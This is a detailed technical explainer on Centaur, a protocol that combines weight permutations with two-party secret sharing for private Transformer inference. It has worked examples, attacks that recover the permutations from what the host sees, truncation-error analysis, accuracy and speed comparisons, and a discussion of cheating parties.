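Knott and colleagues measured the effect in CrypTen with a simple classifier of Yelp reviews, whose embedding table held 32 numbers for each of 519,820 words. CrypTen was roughly 300 to 1,000 times slower than PyTorch, mostly because of the embedding, but two parties still needed only 0.03 seconds per review in batches of 32. The table was also secret-shared in that test, so the parties had to exchange messages to multiply by it.

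The embedding algorithm of Luo and colleagues leaves out the position information that BERT and GPT-2 add to each token. Because this information does not depend on what the text says, the owner can shuffle it by π and add it to its own share.

BERT applies LayerNorm next, and the host computes it on shuffled values. GPT-2 instead applies LayerNorm at the start of each attention and feed-forward step. The weights are permuted the same way in both models because LayerNorm leaves the features in the order π.

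The servers then compute the queries:

(X_Eπ)(W_Qπ)ᵀ = X_E ππᵀ W_Qᵀ = X_E W_Qᵀ = Q

The two permutations cancel, so Q, K and V have their features in the original order. In STIP, the host would then see the true queries, so Yuan and colleagues also permute the output side of W_Q and W_K. Centaur's host has only a random share of Q, so keeping the features in their original order does not expose the queries.

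Because the columns of Q, K and V stay in their original order, the owner and host can also split their shares at the same columns, with one block for each attention head. STIP has to keep each head's features together when it permutes queries and keys, whereas in Centaur π can be any of the d! possible orders.

### The rest of the Transformer layer

The attention calculation multiplies shares by shares and uses softmax. It leaves the owner and host with shares of O₃, the weighted averages of the values, with the features again in their original order. The attention output layer puts them back into the order π:

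O₃(πᵀW_O)ᵀ = O₃W_Oᵀπ = O₄π

The order matters because the model next adds the attention step's input, X_E, to its output, O₄. The servers can add their shares of X_Eπ to their shares of O₄π without sending a message. If O₄ were in its original order, they would be adding unrelated features.

The printed form, W_Oπ, gives O₃πᵀW_Oᵀ instead. This shuffles the input rather than the output, so each feature is multiplied by weights meant for another. W_O is square, so the sizes still match and the mistake is easy to miss. With the small matrix W above and the input (5, 8, 2), the correct form πᵀW gives the expected (18, 9, 26), while Wπ gives (18, 11, 18), which is not a reordering of the true result.

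In the feed-forward layer, the first matrix takes the data from the order π to the order π₂. The input is L₁, the result of the LayerNorm that follows attention:

(L₁π)(π₂ᵀW₁π)ᵀ = L₁ ππᵀ W₁ᵀπ₂ = L₁W₁ᵀπ₂

The owner needs π₂ because the host is about to see these k numbers when it applies GELU. GELU's output, G, keeps the order π₂, and the second matrix restores π:

(Gπ₂)(πᵀW₂π₂)ᵀ = G π₂π₂ᵀ W₂ᵀπ = GW₂ᵀπ

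The servers add L₁π to this result, and after one more LayerNorm, the next layer begins with its input in the order π.

Each of these additions requires both tables to have the same order, so the owner must use the same π from the embedding to the last layer. The permutation π₂ affects only the two matrices within a feed-forward layer, so the owner could draw a new one for every layer, as in STIP, but Luo and colleagues list only one for the whole model.

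### Adding the biases

Most linear layers in BERT and GPT-2 also add a bias, a row B of learned constants, to every token's result. Its entries must be in the same order as the output's, so the attention output uses B_Oπ, and the two feed-forward steps use B₁π₂ and B₂π. Luo and colleagues use these forms in their main text, but their appendix gives B₁π, which is impossible because B₁ has k entries and π reorders only d. The host receives the shuffled biases, and one of the two servers adds them to its share.

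Queries, keys and values need different treatment because they come out in their original order, so the host would have to receive their biases in that order too. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues have the owner split these biases into shares and send one share to the host. Each server then adds its share to its result, again without exchanging messages during the query.

A simpler solution is for the owner, which knows every bias, to add the whole bias to its own share while the host does nothing.

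### The output layer

The last Transformer layer outputs shares of a hidden state H in the order π. The next steps depend on the model. BERT applies a pooling layer with square weights W_P, then tanh, which maps each number to between −1 and 1, and then multiplies by W_C to get a score for each possible answer.

The host computes tanh on reconstructed values, so these values have to be in shuffled order:

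(Hπ)(πᵀW_Pπ)ᵀ = HW_Pᵀπ

The printed form, W_Pπ, would cancel the shuffle and give HW_Pᵀ. This time the arithmetic would be right, but the host would see the pooled features in their true order. In the algorithm, the owner also sends its share of the pooling layer's input at this point, but it should send its share of the output.

Let T be the result of tanh. The final scores are

(Tπ)(W_Cπ)ᵀ = TW_Cᵀ = Y

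The printed formula uses W_C without π and would combine shuffled features with unshuffled weights.

GPT-2 has no pooling layer and reuses its embedding table as the output matrix. The host can use one copy of the permuted table for both embedding and output, because (Hπ)(W_Eπ)ᵀ = HW_Eᵀ.

These formulas give the scores in their original order. But Luo and colleagues state that the two servers end with shares of Yπ, and that the client recovers the answer as Yππᵀ = Y. This works only if the model has exactly d outputs, since π reorders d items, but a yes-or-no classifier has two outputs and GPT-2 has 50,257.

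The owner could solve this with a separate permutation π_c of the right size, as in STIP. It would send the host π_cᵀW_Cπ and give π_c to the client. This would hide from the host which row of W_C belongs to which answer, but it would not improve the client's privacy, because each server sees only a random share of the scores.

The owner could also leave the scores in their original order. The client would then have no permutation to undo and would not need π, so the owner could avoid the risk of a client passing π to the host.

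### One token from start to finish

The procedure works exactly as Luo and colleagues describe when a model has as many outputs as features. Suppose the hospital's vocabulary has only two words, "cough" and "fever", and the model uses three features to score three diagnoses. The model consists of an embedding and one linear layer, with the matrix W from above and the bias B = (1, 2, 3). All arithmetic is modulo 100.

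```
W_E  =  1 4 3  (cough)      W_Eπ  =  3 1 4      Bπ  =  3 1 2
        5 8 2  (fever)               2 5 8
```

Without protection, the word "fever" becomes (5, 8, 2), the linear layer turns this into (9, 26, 18), and adding the bias gives (10, 28, 21). The second diagnosis has the highest score.

In the protected version, the host receives W_Eπ and πᵀWπ, and the client receives π. The client writes "fever" as the one-hot row (0, 1). It draws 46 and 83 at random for the owner, which leaves 54 and 18 for the host.

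| Step | Model owner | Cloud host | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the one-hot row | 46, 83 | 54, 18 | 0, 1 |
| Embedding with W_Eπ | 4, 61, 48 | 98, 44, 60 | 2, 5, 8 |
| Linear layer with πᵀWπ | 70, 69, 48 | 48, 40, 78 | 18, 9, 26 |
| Owner adds Bπ | 73, 70, 50 | 48, 40, 78 | 21, 10, 28 |

The owner's first number after the embedding is 46 × 3 + 83 × 2 = 304, which is 4 modulo 100. In the linear layer, the owner multiplies its three numbers by the first row of πᵀWπ and gets 0 × 4 + 2 × 61 + 1 × 48 = 170, which is 70 modulo 100. The host does the same with its own numbers. The last column is only a check, since neither server can compute it from what it has.

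Both servers send their last row to the client. The client adds the two rows entry by entry (73 + 48, 70 + 40, 50 + 78) and keeps the last two digits of each sum, which gives (21, 10, 28). It then multiplies this row by πᵀ, which moves the first entry to the end and gives (10, 28, 21), the same scores as the unprotected model. With real fixed-point numbers, the client would also divide each entry by 65,536 to turn it back into a decimal.

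## Attention and the nonlinear functions

Centaur's linear layers require no messages because the owner and the host both have the permuted weights. Attention also contains two products that involve no weights: QKᵀ, which scores every token against every other, and the weighted average of the values V. The owner and the host have only shares of Q, K and V, so they must exchange messages to compute these products. For softmax, GELU and LayerNorm, the owner sends its share to the host, which computes the function on permuted numbers.

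### Multiplying two shared numbers

The owner holds shares x₀ and y₀ of two secrets, x and y, and the host holds x₁ and y₁. The product xy includes the terms x₀y₁ and x₁y₀, each of which combines a share from the owner with one from the host. Neither can send its share to the other, because the recipient would then have both shares of a secret and could reconstruct it.

The cryptographer Donald Beaver published a solution in 1992. A dealer draws two random numbers, a and b, computes c = ab, and gives each server a share of all three. These numbers are a *Beaver triple*. They have nothing to do with x and y, so the dealer can prepare them before the query. To multiply, each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. The servers exchange the results and reconstruct

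e = x − a and f = y − b

Both servers now know e and f, but these reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random and neither server knows them. The product follows from

xy = (e + a)(f + b) = ef + eb + fa + c

Each server multiplies its shares of a and b by the known numbers e and f, then adds its share of c. Only one of them, here the owner, also adds ef.

The table does this for 7 × 5, modulo 100.

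| | Model owner | Cloud host | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of x | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| Shares of y | 81 | 24 | 5 |
| Shares of a | 71 | 52 | 23 |
| Shares of b | 19 | 39 | 58 |
| Shares of c = ab | 88 | 46 | 34 |
| x − a, which they exchange | 91 | 93 | e = 84 |
| y − b, which they exchange | 62 | 85 | f = 47 |
| Shares of xy | 69 | 66 | 35 |

The owner computes 84 × 47 + 84 × 19 + 47 × 71 + 88 = 8,969, which is 69 modulo 100. The host leaves out the ef term and computes 84 × 39 + 47 × 52 + 46 = 5,766, which is 66 modulo 100.

 

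Zheng and colleagues' general formula for this step includes ef twice, so it would give 83 here instead of 35. Their detailed attention algorithm uses the correct form.

The servers need a new triple for each product, because reusing the mask *a* for a different secret would reveal the difference between the two secrets. Reusing *a* for the same secret is harmless, because the servers only see the same masked value again. Zheng and colleagues use this in PermLLM. A text generator's keys and values for earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the parties exchange masked values only for the newest token. Luo and colleagues leave such a cache to future work, arguing that it involves steps such as top-k selection that are hard to do on shares. But those steps are for shrinking a cache, and storing old shares does not require them.

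The same algebra works for matrices. The dealer draws random matrices A and B, with the shapes of Q and K, and computes C = ABᵀ. The servers reconstruct E = Q − A and F = K − B, and then

QKᵀ = EFᵀ + EBᵀ + AFᵀ + C

This takes one round of messages, whatever the size of the matrices. In BERT-base, each attention head has 64 features, so for 128 tokens each server sends 16,384 masked numbers, or 131 kilobytes.

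In Centaur, the client deals the triples, so it knows A. If it also saw Q − A in the messages between the servers, it could compute Q, which depends on the owner's weights. The servers therefore have to encrypt their connection.

### One attention head, step by step

The owner and host start with shares of Q, K and V, each of which has n rows, one per token, and d_h columns. They multiply Q by Kᵀ with a triple, scale the result and add the mask M, which gives them shares of

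O₁ = QKᵀ/√d_h + M

The scaling needs no messages because √d_h is a known number.

The host computes softmax next, but it must not see O₁ in its true order, because Luo and colleagues recovered almost complete texts from such scores. The permutation π cancelled out when the servers computed Q and K, so they use another permutation, π₁, of size n × n. They hold π₁ in shares too and use a second triple to multiply O₁ by it, which gives each server a share of O₁π₁. Multiplying on the right reorders the columns, which stand for the tokens that receive attention, but leaves the rows in text order.

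The owner sends its share of O₁π₁ to the host, which adds its own share and applies softmax to each row. The result is O₂π₁, the attention weights with their columns in the same shuffled order. The host splits O₂π₁ into two new shares and returns one to the owner.

Next, the servers must average the values with these weights. The rows of V are still in text order, so the servers first multiply V by π₁ᵀ on the left, which gives its rows the same order as the shuffled weights. The permutations cancel in the final product:

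(O₂π₁)(π₁ᵀV) = O₂V = O₃

For example, suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and each token's value is a single number: 10, 20 and 30. The weighted average is 5 + 6 + 6 = 17. If π₁ moves the last entry to the front, the weights become (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the values become 30, 10 and 20. The average is still 6 + 5 + 6 = 17. If only the weights were permuted, it would be 21.

Luo and colleagues write Vπ₁ instead of π₁ᵀV. V has d_h columns and π₁ has n rows, so Vπ₁ is defined only when the text has exactly d_h tokens. They probably left out a transpose. In the first version of the paper, they define their multiplication routine as XYᵀ. Under that definition, the second input should be Vᵀπ₁.

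All heads follow the same steps. The servers then place the heads' results side by side and pass them to the attention output layer.

### Who draws π₁, and what the client must send

Luo and colleagues name two different sources for π₁. In their description of the set-up and in their security analysis, the owner draws it together with π and π₂. In their algorithm for the shuffle, the client draws it and sends a share to each server. (The algorithm gives its size as d × d, but attention scores need n × n.)

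Either the owner or the client could draw the permutation π₁, because it does not affect the weights. If the owner drew it during set-up, the owner would need one permutation for every possible text length, and the host would see the same order in every query of a given length. The client can draw a new permutation for each query, so that neither server knows it.

Because π₁ is secret-shared, the servers need full matrix products to apply it. If the owner knew π₁, the servers could use the more efficient shuffle from PermLLM, in which one party reorders the numbers directly.

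The traffic that Luo and colleagues measured indicates that all the attention heads in a layer share one permutation, π₁. They report 0.562 gigabytes for softmax in BERT-base, which corresponds to a text of 512 tokens, because each score crosses the network twice at eight bytes each time. At that length, the matrix products and shuffles described above total 1.5 gigabytes if the 12 heads in a layer share one π₁, and about 2 gigabytes or more if each head has its own. They report 1.5 gigabytes for the linear layers. The same calculation matches their figures for BERT-large and GPT-2 Large.

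These figures cannot include the triples that the client sends. Luo and colleagues make the client the dealer because it usually has little computing power and a slow connection, but the role is demanding. Each head needs four products of shared matrices: QKᵀ, O₁π₁, π₁ᵀV and the final average. For a 512-token text in BERT-base, the triples total about 1.5 gigabytes for each server. The client could send short random seeds from which the servers generate most of their shares, but C depends on A and B, so one server would still need about 0.7 gigabytes of shares from the client.

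### Two messages for any nonlinear function

Softmax, GELU and LayerNorm all use the same routine:

1. The owner sends the host its share of the shuffled input.
2. The host adds its own share, applies the function, splits the result into new random shares and sends one back.

The host draws new random numbers each time, so the owner sees only random values and the client's exposure is entirely to the host.

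In their first version, Luo and colleagues report two rounds and 128 bits of communication per entry (one 64-bit number in each direction). In CrypTen, the exponential of a single shared number takes eight rounds and 1,024 bits.

Only softmax needs a separate shuffle beforehand. The permuted weights already put the input features of LayerNorm in the order π and those of GELU in the order π₂. If the servers shuffle V at the same time as the scores, one Transformer layer takes 11 rounds: three for matrix products and shuffles, two for softmax, two for GELU and two for each of the two LayerNorms.

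### Why the results come out right

The routine gives correct results only if each function is permutation equivariant. Let x be a row of numbers, let σ be a permutation of its positions, and let xπ be the row whose entry j is entry σ(j) of x. The function f is equivariant if entry j of f(xπ) always equals entry σ(j) of f(x).

GELU treats each entry separately:

GELU(x) = 0.5x(1 + erf(x/√2))

GELU acts on each entry of a vector separately, using erf, a fixed S-shaped curve. If the permutation matrix π moves entry σ(j) of x to position j, then entry j of GELU(xπ) is GELU(x_σ(j)), which is entry σ(j) of GELU(x). Therefore GELU(xπ) = GELU(x)π. The same argument covers tanh in BERT's pooling layer.

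Softmax combines all the entries in a row:

softmax(x)ⱼ = e^(xⱼ − τ) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ − τ), where τ is the largest entry

Subtracting τ, the largest entry, keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer and does not change the result. Neither τ nor the sum depends on the order of the row. Shuffling the row therefore shuffles the result in the same way, and entry j becomes e^(x_σ(j) − τ) divided by the same sum as before. For example, (2, 1, 0) gives about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), and (0, 2, 1) gives about (0.09, 0.67, 0.24).

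LayerNorm uses the row's mean x̄ and variance v, with a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero:

LayerNorm(x)ⱼ = γⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)/√(v + ε) + βⱼ

In layer normalization, shuffling the entries of x leaves their mean x̄ and variance v unchanged, and the host uses the shuffled scale and shift vectors γπ and βπ. Entry j of the output is therefore γ_σ(j)(x_σ(j) − x̄)/√(v + ε) + β_σ(j), which is entry σ(j) of the original result.

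Luo and colleagues extend the argument to LLaMA, Meta's family of text generators, which uses two other functions. RMSNorm divides each entry by the square root of the row's mean square, which again does not depend on the order of the entries. LLaMA then multiplies each feature by a learned number, a step the paper's formula omits. The owner has to shuffle these numbers by π, as it does with γ.

The formula that they give for SwiGLU, x/(1 + e^(−x)), is a simpler function called SiLU or Swish. SwiGLU itself has two inputs, u and w, which come from two different weight matrices:

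SwiGLU(u, w)ⱼ = SiLU(uⱼ) × wⱼ

The function SiLU(u) × w is equivariant if u and w are shuffled by the same permutation σ, since entry j of the result is then SiLU(u_σ(j)) × w_σ(j). The owner must therefore use the same π₂ for the output side of both matrices. The host can reconstruct both u and w, or it can reconstruct only u and leave the multiplication by w to the two servers, which requires another Beaver triple.

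### How many orders are possible

GELU would still work if the servers shuffled the numbers in a table freely. Softmax and LayerNorm would not, because moving a number to another row would change the sums in both rows. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction. It lists Centaur among the protocols that show the shuffled numbers to the client, although in Centaur the host, not the client, sees them.

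Row-wise functions still allow a different shuffle in each row. PermLLM does this and then shuffles the rows as well. Centaur uses one shuffle for all rows, which leaves far fewer possibilities:

| Shuffle | n rows, m columns | 2 rows, 3 columns |
|---|---|---|
| All entries freely | (nm)! | 720 |
| Each row separately, then the rows | n! × (m!)ⁿ | 72 |
| The same shuffle for every row | m! | 6 |

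Centaur's design requires the same shuffle for every row of a matrix. Every token's features must be in the same order to match the next weight matrix, and every row of attention weights must be in the order π₁ for the product with π₁ᵀV to be correct. PermLLM avoids this constraint by restoring the original order after each function.

The number of possible orders for π and π₂ is still enormous, because a model has hundreds or thousands of features. The number for π₁ depends on the length of the text, and a short text has so few possible orders that a host able to recognise the right one can try them all. Luo and colleagues criticise shuffling by token position as weak for short texts, but π₁ also shuffles by token position.

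### How a causal mask reveals π₁

In a text generator, even a long text does not protect π₁. GPT-2's causal mask M adds minus infinity, or in practice a very large negative number, to every score against a later token. In Centaur's printed formulas, the servers add M before they shuffle the columns, so the host sees where the masked scores end up.

Take the three tokens "patient denies pain", with invented scores and a π₁ that moves the last column to the front:

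```
        2  −∞  −∞                −∞   2  −∞
O₁  =   1   3  −∞      O₁π₁  =   −∞   1   3
        0   2   1                 1   0   2
```

The host knows that the first token can attend only to itself. The first row of O₁π₁ has its only ordinary score in the second column, so that column belongs to the first token. The second row also has an ordinary score in the third column, so that column belongs to the second token. The remaining column belongs to the third token. In a longer text, each further row would identify one more column, until the host knew all of π₁ and could restore O₁.

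Drawing a new π₁ for every query does not help, because each table of scores reveals its own shuffle. The servers cannot add the mask after softmax either, because the scores it should exclude would already be in the denominator. Shuffling the rows as well would also fail, because the host could restore their order by counting the unmasked scores in each row.

Shuffling each row separately would hide more. The host would see how many tokens each row can use, but not which column belongs to which token. The servers would have to undo the shuffles before multiplying by V.

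### What the host sees in one layer

BERT has no causal mask, but its host can find π₁ in another way. The host knows the output of every nonlinear function as well as the input, and it has the permuted weights for the next step. Each BERT layer starts from X_Eπ, which the host has just computed as the output of a LayerNorm. It can therefore calculate

(X_Eπ)(W_Qπ)ᵀ = X_E W_Qᵀ

without the owner. Apart from the bias, this is Q, with its features in their true order. The host can obtain K and V in the same way. Its random share of Q tells it nothing, but it does not need that share. LLaMA has no biases at this point, so its host can compute the true QKᵀ directly, and π₁ hides nothing.

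BERT and GPT-2 do have biases for Q and K, and the host has only random shares of them. Let qᵢ and kⱼ be the query and key without their biases, b_Q and b_K. Before scaling, the score of token i against token j is

(qᵢ + b_Q)·(kⱼ + b_K) = qᵢ·kⱼ + (qᵢ + b_Q)·b_K + b_Q·kⱼ

The host can compute the first term. The second is the same for every entry in row i, and the third is the same for every entry in column j. Subtracting each row's mean and then each column's mean removes both unknown terms. The host can do this to its own table of qᵢ·kⱼ/√d_h and to the shuffled scores. Apart from rounding, the two tables then contain the same columns in different orders, and matching the columns gives π₁.

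The features of the hidden states remain in the secret order π, but this does not keep the text safe either. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts from permuted hidden states, and they name Centaur among the schemes they broke.

Luo and colleagues list O₁π₁, O₄π, O₅π₂ and O₆π as the activations the host holds, where O₄ is the output of attention, O₅ the input to GELU and O₆ the output of the feed-forward layer. The model adds earlier activations to O₄ and O₆ before LayerNorm, so the host reconstructs the sums, but it already knows the earlier activations and can subtract them to get O₄π and O₆π. The table covers one layer of BERT-base and a text of 128 tokens. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm at different points but exposes the same kinds of activations.

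| Step | Host reconstructs | Host can compute | Secret order | Numbers reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the layer | nothing new | X_Eπ, from the previous LayerNorm | π | 0 |
| Queries, keys, values | nothing new | Q, K and V without their biases | none | 0 |
| Softmax, 12 heads | O₁π₁ | O₂π₁ | π₁, columns only | 196,608 |
| LayerNorm after attention | (O₄ + X_E)π | O₄π and the output L₁π | π | 98,304 |
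| GELU | O₅π₂ | the output Gπ₂ | π₂ | 393,216 |
| LayerNorm after the feed-forward layer | (O₆ + L₁)π | O₆π and the next layer's input | π | 98,304 |

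## Whether the client gets the right answer

If every party follows the protocol and all arithmetic is exact, Centaur's client gets the same answer the original model would give. In practice, rounding introduces small errors and, rarely, a very large one. If a party deviates from the protocol, the client can get a wrong answer without noticing.

### Why the shuffles cancel

Following one Transformer layer is enough to prove the exact case for a model of any depth. Let H be the hidden state that the original BERT would have at the start of the layer, and suppose the owner's and host's shares add up to Hπ. With the corrected forms of the permuted weights, π₁ and π₂ cancel within the layer, and attention and the feed-forward step both return their results in the order π. The owner and host therefore end the layer with shares of H′π, where H′ is the original model's next hidden state.

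The next layer starts under the same condition as this one. The embedding layer also meets that condition, so the condition holds throughout the model and the client can recover the original scores at the end. The same argument works for GPT-2.

Luo and colleagues state this result as a theorem, but their proof covers only the operations on shares. Proving it for the nonlinear functions also requires the equivariance argument.

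The numbers must also fit within the modulus. With a modulus of 2⁶⁴ and 16 binary digits after the point, a product must stay below about 2.1 billion in size. Ordinary activations do, but software often implements the causal mask by setting scores to the most negative number available, about −3.4 × 10³⁸, which is far too large to encode. A value such as −10,000 works just as well, because e^(−10,000) rounds to zero on an ordinary computer.

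### Rounding and truncation

Rounding to 16 binary digits after the point changes a number by at most 1/131,072. A matrix product adds up many such errors. In BERT-base, which has 768 features, rounding the weights typically changes each result by about 0.0001 when the activations are about size 1.

The nonlinear functions add very little error, because the host computes them in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and rounds only the result. In softmax, this rounding turns any attention weight below 1/131,072 into zero.

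After a multiplication, the servers restore the scale by *truncation*, in which each divides its own share and drops the remainder. *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an 8-bit example of how this can fail. The modulus is 256, the secret is 75, and the servers divide by 16, so the result should be 4. One server treats its share as positive, and the other treats its own as negative.

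| | Model owner | Cloud host | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 75 | 245 | −170 | 75 |
| After truncation | 15 | −10 | 5 |
| Different shares of 75 | 43 | −224 | −181, which is 75 modulo 256 |
| After truncation | 2 | −14 | −12 |

The shares 245 and −170 give 5 instead of 4 because each server dropped a different remainder. Such last-bit errors are common but hardly affect the client's answer, since each one is only 1/65,536 at full size. An attacker may, however, be able to use them to extract weights.

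The shares 43 and −224 add up to −181, which equals the secret, 75, only modulo 256. Dividing the shares by 16 turns this difference of 256 into an error of 16 in the result. For this secret, 75 of the 256 possible random draws cause this error.

At full size, a truncation failure changes a number by about 4.3 billion. The formula of Knott and colleagues gives a failure chance of about one in 4.3 billion for a result of size 1, and the chance grows in proportion to the result's size. One BERT-base inference on 128 tokens involves about 14 million truncations, not counting the shuffles. If the results have an average size of 1, about one such inference in 300 will contain a failure.

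*High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (2020) reports that these failures became a problem in a training run with over 7 billion secure multiplications. In training, a failure can permanently replace a weight with a random number. Centaur's weights never change, so a failure affects only the current query. Its severity depends on where it happens. A positive attention score that drops by 4.3 billion removes one token's attention to another in a single head, whereas an error of that size just before LayerNorm makes all of a token's other features negligible.

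Using more binary digits reduces rounding errors but makes failures more likely, because every encoded number is larger. Zhou and colleagues tested an image classifier with 26 binary digits and a modulus of 2⁶⁴, settings that the developers of the Piranha framework had recommended. Accuracy fell from 88.31 to 10.60 percent, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Piranha's developers had missed the problem because their test code used a fixed number where the protocol calls for a random one. In *SoK*, a survey of truncation methods, Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle (2025) report that about 15 digits suit a 64-bit modulus. Luo and colleagues do not say how many digits they used.

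Exact truncation prevents both kinds of error, but it requires several rounds of messages, which Centaur's linear layers are designed to avoid. Most of Centaur's truncations on shares could be eliminated without these extra rounds. The attention output and both feed-forward results go straight to the host for LayerNorm or GELU, so the servers could leave them unscaled and let the host divide them after reconstruction, when no wrap-around is possible. The same works for attention scores if the servers encode π₁ as plain zeros and ones. Only Q, K, V and the averaged values, about a third of the total, would still need truncation on shares.

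Encoding π₁ this way matters even more for text generators. If the servers scaled π₁ like other matrices, they would have to truncate the scores again after the shuffle, and truncation is ten thousand times as likely to fail on a masked score of −10,000 as on a score of 1. GPT-2 Large has about 5.9 million masked scores for a 128-token text, so about 14 would fail. Each failure would make the masked score hugely positive, so a token would give its full attention to a later token it should not see.

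### Accuracy tests

Luo and colleagues tested BERT on five tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark for language understanding. The model must judge whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), how similar two sentences are (STS-B), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). For GPT-2, they measured perplexity on two collections of Wikipedia articles. They retrained the models for SecFormer and MPCFormer.

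| | Original model | Centaur | SecFormer | MPCFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 87.8 |
| CoLA | 61.7 | 61.7 | 61.3 | 0.0 |
| STS-B | 90.2 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 52.1 |
| MRPC | 90.6 | 90.6 | 88.7 | 81.4 |
| RTE | 75.5 | 75.5 | 72.6 | 59.2 |
| **BERT-large average** (higher is better) | 82.1 | 82.1 | 80.8 | 56.1 |
| Wikitext-2 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
| Wikitext-103 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 140.6 | 402.5 |
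| **GPT-2 Large average** (lower is better) | 15.2 | 15.2 | 119.1 | 248.5 |

SecFormer's two perplexities average 116.05, although the printed average is 119.1. MPCFormer's 81.4 on MRPC is only 0.2 above what a model would score by calling every pair a paraphrase. The gaps are smaller for BERT-base. Centaur again matches the original at 79.7, while SecFormer scores 78.8 and MPCFormer 75.4.

Centaur does better because its host computes the original softmax and GELU, the same functions the weights were trained with. SecFormer replaces only softmax, which lowers BERT-large's scores slightly after retraining but makes GPT-2 Large far worse. MPCFormer also replaces GELU. Retraining raised its BERT-large average from 36.7 to 56.1 but did not help GPT-2 Large, whose perplexity was 245.3 before retraining. A better training recipe might narrow these gaps, but Centaur needs no retraining.

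All 14 of Centaur's scores, across both sizes of BERT and GPT-2, equal the original model's to one decimal place, which is suspiciously neat. Luo and colleagues report the same perfect match for Puma, which keeps the original functions but approximates them on shares. But *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists small losses for Puma, from 91.6 to 91.4 on QNLI and from 68.6 to 68.4 on RTE. Luo and colleagues may have copied the original scores for protocols that leave the model unchanged. Centaur should still come very close to the original, since it has fewer sources of error than Puma.

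Luo and colleagues also ran Centaur on LLaMA-7B, but they measured only its efficiency and expected the accuracy to carry over. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, notes that most evaluations of cryptographic inference stop at models the size of BERT. Larger models need more truncations per token, which raises the risk of a failure.

### What happens when a party cheats

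The host can change an answer with a single addition. In the earlier example with the word "fever", the host's final share was (48, 40, 78). If it adds 30 to the first number, the client reconstructs the scores as (51, 10, 28) and restores their original order, (10, 28, 51). The top-scoring diagnosis changes from the second to the third. The client can't detect the change, because the altered share looks just as random as the correct one.

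The host has even more freedom in the nonlinear steps, which it computes alone. For example, it could replace the output of softmax with equal weights for every token. The owner receives only a random share of the result and has nothing to compare it with.

The owner can run a different model from the one it advertises, perhaps a smaller one that is cheaper to serve. The host sees only shuffled weights and the client sees none, so neither can check which model the owner is running.

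A client can deal bad Beaver triples. In the earlier multiplication of 7 by 5, the third number of the triple was 34. If the client had dealt shares of 44, the servers would have obtained 45 instead of 35. This mainly spoils the client's own answer, but a client might also do it to feed unusual values into the model and learn about the weights from the results.

### Protection against cheating

*Maliciously secure* protocols detect parties that deviate from the protocol. Cheng and colleagues designed Mosformer to do this for BERT and GPT-2. The client and the model owner split their data among three servers, and at most one server is assumed to cheat. If the servers detect cheating, they stop, so a cheater can prevent an answer but can't pass off a wrong one as correct.

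Mosformer splits each secret into three shares and gives each of three servers two of them. For example, 7 could be split into 62, 81 and 64, which add up to 7 modulo 100. One server holds 62 and 81, another holds 81 and 64, and the last holds 64 and 62. To reconstruct the secret, the last server needs the 81, which both of the others can send. If one of them sends 91 instead, the last server can detect the change because the two values differ.

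The servers also attach secret tags, called message authentication codes, to results. A tag is the result multiplied by a random key that no server knows. With the key 37, the tag for 7 is 259, or 59 modulo 100. A server that changes the 7 to 8 would also have to add 37 to the tag, which it can't do without knowing the key, and real keys are far too large to guess reliably.

Comparisons and nonlinear functions need prepared random data, much as multiplication in Centaur needs triples. In Mosformer, one server prepares this data as a pair of keys for the other two, which expand them into shares of a list that should be all zeros except for a single 1. Before using the list, they check that its entries add up to 1 and that the 1 is in the right place. Centaur's servers do not check the client's triples this way.

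Cheng and colleagues measured the overhead of this protection by rerunning the protocol without the checks. The table gives their results on a 1-gigabit-per-second network, for 128 tokens with BERT-base and 64 with the smallest GPT-2.

| | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, during the query | 20 s, 1.15 GB | 59 s, 4.60 GB |
| BERT-base, preparation | 323 s, 40.4 GB | 548 s, 67.4 GB |
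| GPT-2, during the query | 10 s, 0.45 GB | 39 s, 3.07 GB |
| GPT-2, preparation | 160 s, 20.2 GB | 274 s, 33.7 GB |

Accuracy falls slightly. At full precision, BERT-base dropped from 90.6 to 90.2 on QNLI and GPT-2's perplexity rose from 37.5 to 37.6, mainly because of fixed-point arithmetic. To save time, Mosformer normally uses fewer bits for the nonlinear functions, with six after the binary point for GELU. This lowers the QNLI score to 89.1 and raises perplexity to 38.4.

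Mosformer does not stop a model owner from supplying the wrong model, because the servers can check only that they computed correctly with the weights they received. To rule out a substitution, the owner would have to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights in advance and prove, without revealing them, that the servers received the same ones.

Centaur could not easily adopt Mosformer's checks because it has only two computing servers, so there is no second copy of a share to compare. Tags could protect the additions and multiplications, but not the nonlinear steps, where the host creates the result itself. To check softmax, another party would have to repeat the calculation on the same shuffled activations, which would expose them to that party too. The owner could instead pose as a client and send test texts whose correct answers it knows. This would catch a host that cheats often,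 but probably not one that alters a few chosen answers.

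## Running time and data sent

Luo and colleagues built Centaur on CrypTen and timed it on three servers, each with one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. They used software to slow the connections between the servers. One setting imitates a local network, with 3 gigabits per second and a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds. Another imitates a slow long-distance link, with 100 megabits per second and 80 milliseconds. They also timed Puma, MPCFormer and SecFormer in these settings and averaged ten runs of each.

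| Seconds per inference | Centaur | MPCFormer | SecFormer | Puma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, local | 9.83 | 50.03 | 70.18 | 238.17 |
| BERT-large, long-distance | 152.35 | 960.84 | 1,160.63 | 4,624.01 |
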